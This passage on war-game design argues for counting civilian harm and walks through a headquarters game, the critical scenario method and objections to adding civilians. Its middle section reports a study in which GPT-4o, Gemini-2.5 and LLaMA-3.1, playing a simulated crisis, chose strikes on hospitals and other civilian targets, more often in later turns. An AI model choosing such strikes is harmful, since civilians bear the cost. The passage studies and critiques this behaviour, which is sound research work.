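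The game had six vignettes, or short situations, from a large war in the near future. Together they covered fighting at sea, in the air, on land and in cities, as well as operations with allies or near allied territory. In each vignette, players acted as a military headquarters. They set the commander's aims, drew up options, chose one, planned the mission, carried it out and assessed the results.

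At every step, the designers gave the players some guidance, such as the commander's aims or a set of options, and asked what information about civilians they wanted, which decision it would support, and where they could get it. The players therefore spent most of the game working out what a headquarters would need to know. This exercise is well suited to addressing the second failure in the 2024 report, because a staff that has never asked where civilians are is unlikely to find out in the middle of a battle.

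According to the designers, players increasingly saw protecting civilians as a military advantage. More precise targeting would make better use of weapons when forces had to fight from a great distance. Fewer civilian deaths would give the enemy less material for propaganda, which might otherwise interrupt an advance. Identifying risks early would give a commander more options, and a shared approach would make it easier to fight alongside allies. The designers also noted that the command lacked a unit to assess and track civilian harm.

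The account is weak evidence that such a game changes decisions. It comes from the people who ran the game, and CNA had already recommended this approach in 2024. It includes no score and no comparison group that played the same vignettes without the questions about civilians. Players who spend days answering questions about civilian harm may well call it important by the end. A better test would include both groups, give them the same choice of targets at the end, and compare their choices.

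The four checks give a mixed result. At every step, both the story and the questions included civilians, which is more than most versions of the port game did. But all the players acted as parts of the headquarters, so nobody played a mayor, a hospital director or a family deciding whether to leave.

The argument from military advantage also leaves out of the score any harm to civilians that doesn't reduce the chance of winning. Suppose a seventh vignette has a village that nobody outside will ever hear about, and sparing it delays the force by three days and saves no weapons. If civilians matter only because protecting them helps to win, the players have no reason to spare it. Lewis and colleagues define their approach as considering risks to civilians along with risks to the mission and to the force, which leaves room for counting civilians for their own sake. A vignette in which protecting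 civilians conflicts with the other two aims would show whether the players count them that way.

### Language models as players

Researchers can also have language models play a war game, which makes it easy to repeat. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of a single invented crisis, in which a country called Oceana attacks its neighbour. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played ten games set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

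In each game, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half were actions such as diplomatic moves, patrols and sanctions. The other half were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital, and five on targets that served both, such as a railway station.

Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. He also assigned each of these ten targets an expected number of civilian deaths, then calculated the average per strike and the highest number for a single strike in each game.

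| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Strikes on civilian targets per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on targets with both uses per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the others to strike a civilian target at least once. Its average number of such strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only from Gemini-2.5's. The region made little difference, but the strikes were much more common in later turns. Across the three models, the chance that a game included a strike on a civilian target in any one turn rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five, so a test that stopped after four turns would have missed most of these strikes.

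Drinkall cautions that half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. He also notes that he had no human players for comparison, and that other prompts or another crisis might have produced different results. He presents the findings as a comparison of the three models in this setting, not as a forecast of what any model would do in a real war. Newer models may also behave differently. In the simulated harvest described earlier, which used more recent models, a few lines of instructions greatly changed how often the models ran over animals.

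The death figures are also rough. For each target, Drinkall averaged three of the deadliest recent attacks he could identify. The hospital figure, 210, comes from attacks that killed 60, 100 and 471 people, so one attack accounts for most of it. The paper also labels some targets inconsistently, listing 64 deaths for an airport in the main text but for a refugee camp in the appendix. The strike descriptions given to the models mentioned civilian harm but not the number of deaths, so the averages don't show that a model weighed 210 deaths against a military gain.

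The scoring assigns no expected civilian deaths to strikes on military targets, so it leaves out anyone killed beside an airbase or inside a weapons factory. The average number of deaths per strike can also fall while the total rises. If a model bombs one residential district, the total and the average are both 221. If it also bombs ten bridges, at 5 deaths each, the total rises to 271 but the average falls to about 25. Counting the strikes and recording the worst one partly corrects for this, but an auditor would also want the total.

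### Who gains, who loses and by what power

Scenario exercises often have no umpires and no score, so the auditor has fewer places to look for omitted parties. George Cairns, George Wright and colleagues developed the critical scenario method, which adds questions about interests and power to a common way of writing scenarios. These questions apply to imagined futures, unlike the boundary questions used earlier to find affected parties.

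In outline, the group works through these steps:

1. Agree on a question and how far ahead to look.
2. List the forces that could change the answer, and group the related ones.
3. Describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each group of forces.
4. Choose the two groups that are both very uncertain and likely to matter most.
5. Combine their outcomes into four scenarios, and write a story for each.
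6. List everyone involved in or affected by each story, including people with no influence over it.
7. Ask where this future is heading, whether it is desirable, who gains and who loses by what mechanisms of power, and what anyone should do about it.

The questions in the last step come from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. Without the last two steps, a group may write four stories about what could happen to its own organisation and include everyone else only as background.

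Suppose a group uses the method to ask what the port city will be like ten years after the war. It decides that the greatest uncertainties are whether foreign investment arrives and whether the people who fled come back.

| | Most residents return | Few residents return |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment arrives** | A crowded, growing port | A modern port that newcomers run |
| **No investment arrives** | Families rebuild slowly by themselves | A garrison in a half-empty city |

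The group might rank the modern port as the best future if it judges by the tonnage passing through the docks. It then lists who gains, such as the shipping company, the building contractors and a government that collects port fees. The losers include fishermen whose harbour has become a container terminal, and families whose homes the contractors cleared.

The most useful question is what power makes them lose. In this story, the government lets people reclaim a house only if they have the title deed, and most of the deeds burned with the land registry. The families therefore lose their houses partly because of the war and partly because an official wrote a rule that excluded other evidence, such as tax bills or neighbours' testimony. The group can add the option of accepting such evidence to its plans, which it couldn't have done if it had written only "some residents do not return".

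The method depends heavily on who takes part. A group of investors and officials might never think of the burned deeds, and might describe the fishermen as helpless when they would in fact blockade the harbour. The question about power can also lead a group to blame someone for every loss, including losses that nobody could have prevented. The method also assigns no weights, so people who agree about who loses can still disagree about which future is best.

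Before play, a war game's designers can use the questions in the last two steps to help decide which roles and rules the game needs. Afterwards, the players can ask the same questions about the situation at the end of the game, because the families outside the land office may not agree with the umpires that the outcome was a victory.

### Do civilians make a game unwieldy or political?

Designers have practical reasons to keep a game small. If umpires need five minutes to rule on each player's move, four civilian roles add 200 minutes to a ten-turn game. Each role also needs a briefing, rules and a player. Residents might add nothing useful to a game about refuelling ships in mid-ocean, since a model only has to be adequate for its purpose.

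But including civilians doesn't always require more players. The port game needed only one more line in its results to show that the fast plan killed 1,200 more residents. A population map adds Wong's first layer without any rules of behaviour. The umpires can also announce the effects on residents after every turn, preferably as a range, so that a guess doesn't look like a measurement. If the game has room for only one civilian player, that player shouldn't have to speak for everybody, because the port's shipping agents and its hospital patients may want different things.

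Simplifying a game may also affect how people play it. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that players are more likely to escalate, even to nuclear use, in highly abstract, computer-assisted war games because these games hide the ethical consequences of war. Drinkall's simulations can't test this hypothesis, since he didn't compare abstract games with realistic ones. But a designer who removes the residents to save time can't assume that players will make the same choices as they would with the residents included.

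The other objection is that adding civilians brings politics into a technical exercise or tilts the result against using force. But the port game's score was never purely technical, because somebody decided that a day was worth 20 soldiers' lives and that a resident's death was worth nothing. Leaving the residents out is as much a choice about what counts as winning as including them, though it is harder to see.

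Leaving them out can also make the game less realistic. *The Human Factor* (2022) points out that the US military routinely limits its operations to comply with treaties, and sometimes follows rules that don't bind it. For example, the United States isn't party to the two 1977 protocols on protecting victims of war, but its defence department has adopted their key principles. Officers who practise in a game without such limits are preparing for operations that their own lawyers wouldn't allow.

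The worry about bias is reasonable, since a designer could give residents' deaths such a large weight that no attack ever wins. As with any disputed party, the designer can publish the result with and without the residents' deaths, along with the break-even weight. Counting civilians also doesn't always favour restraint. Suppose that hunger and disease under Red's occupation kill 500 residents a day, and that the slow plan takes three days longer than the fast one, even allowing for the blocked road. Under the slow plan, 1,500 more residents would die because of the delay and 1,200 fewer would die from shelling, so the fast plan would be better for the residents as well as for Blue.

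If a sponsor still decides to leave the residents out, the page with the scores should include a note that they measure only days and soldiers, and do not show which plan is best for the people of the city.
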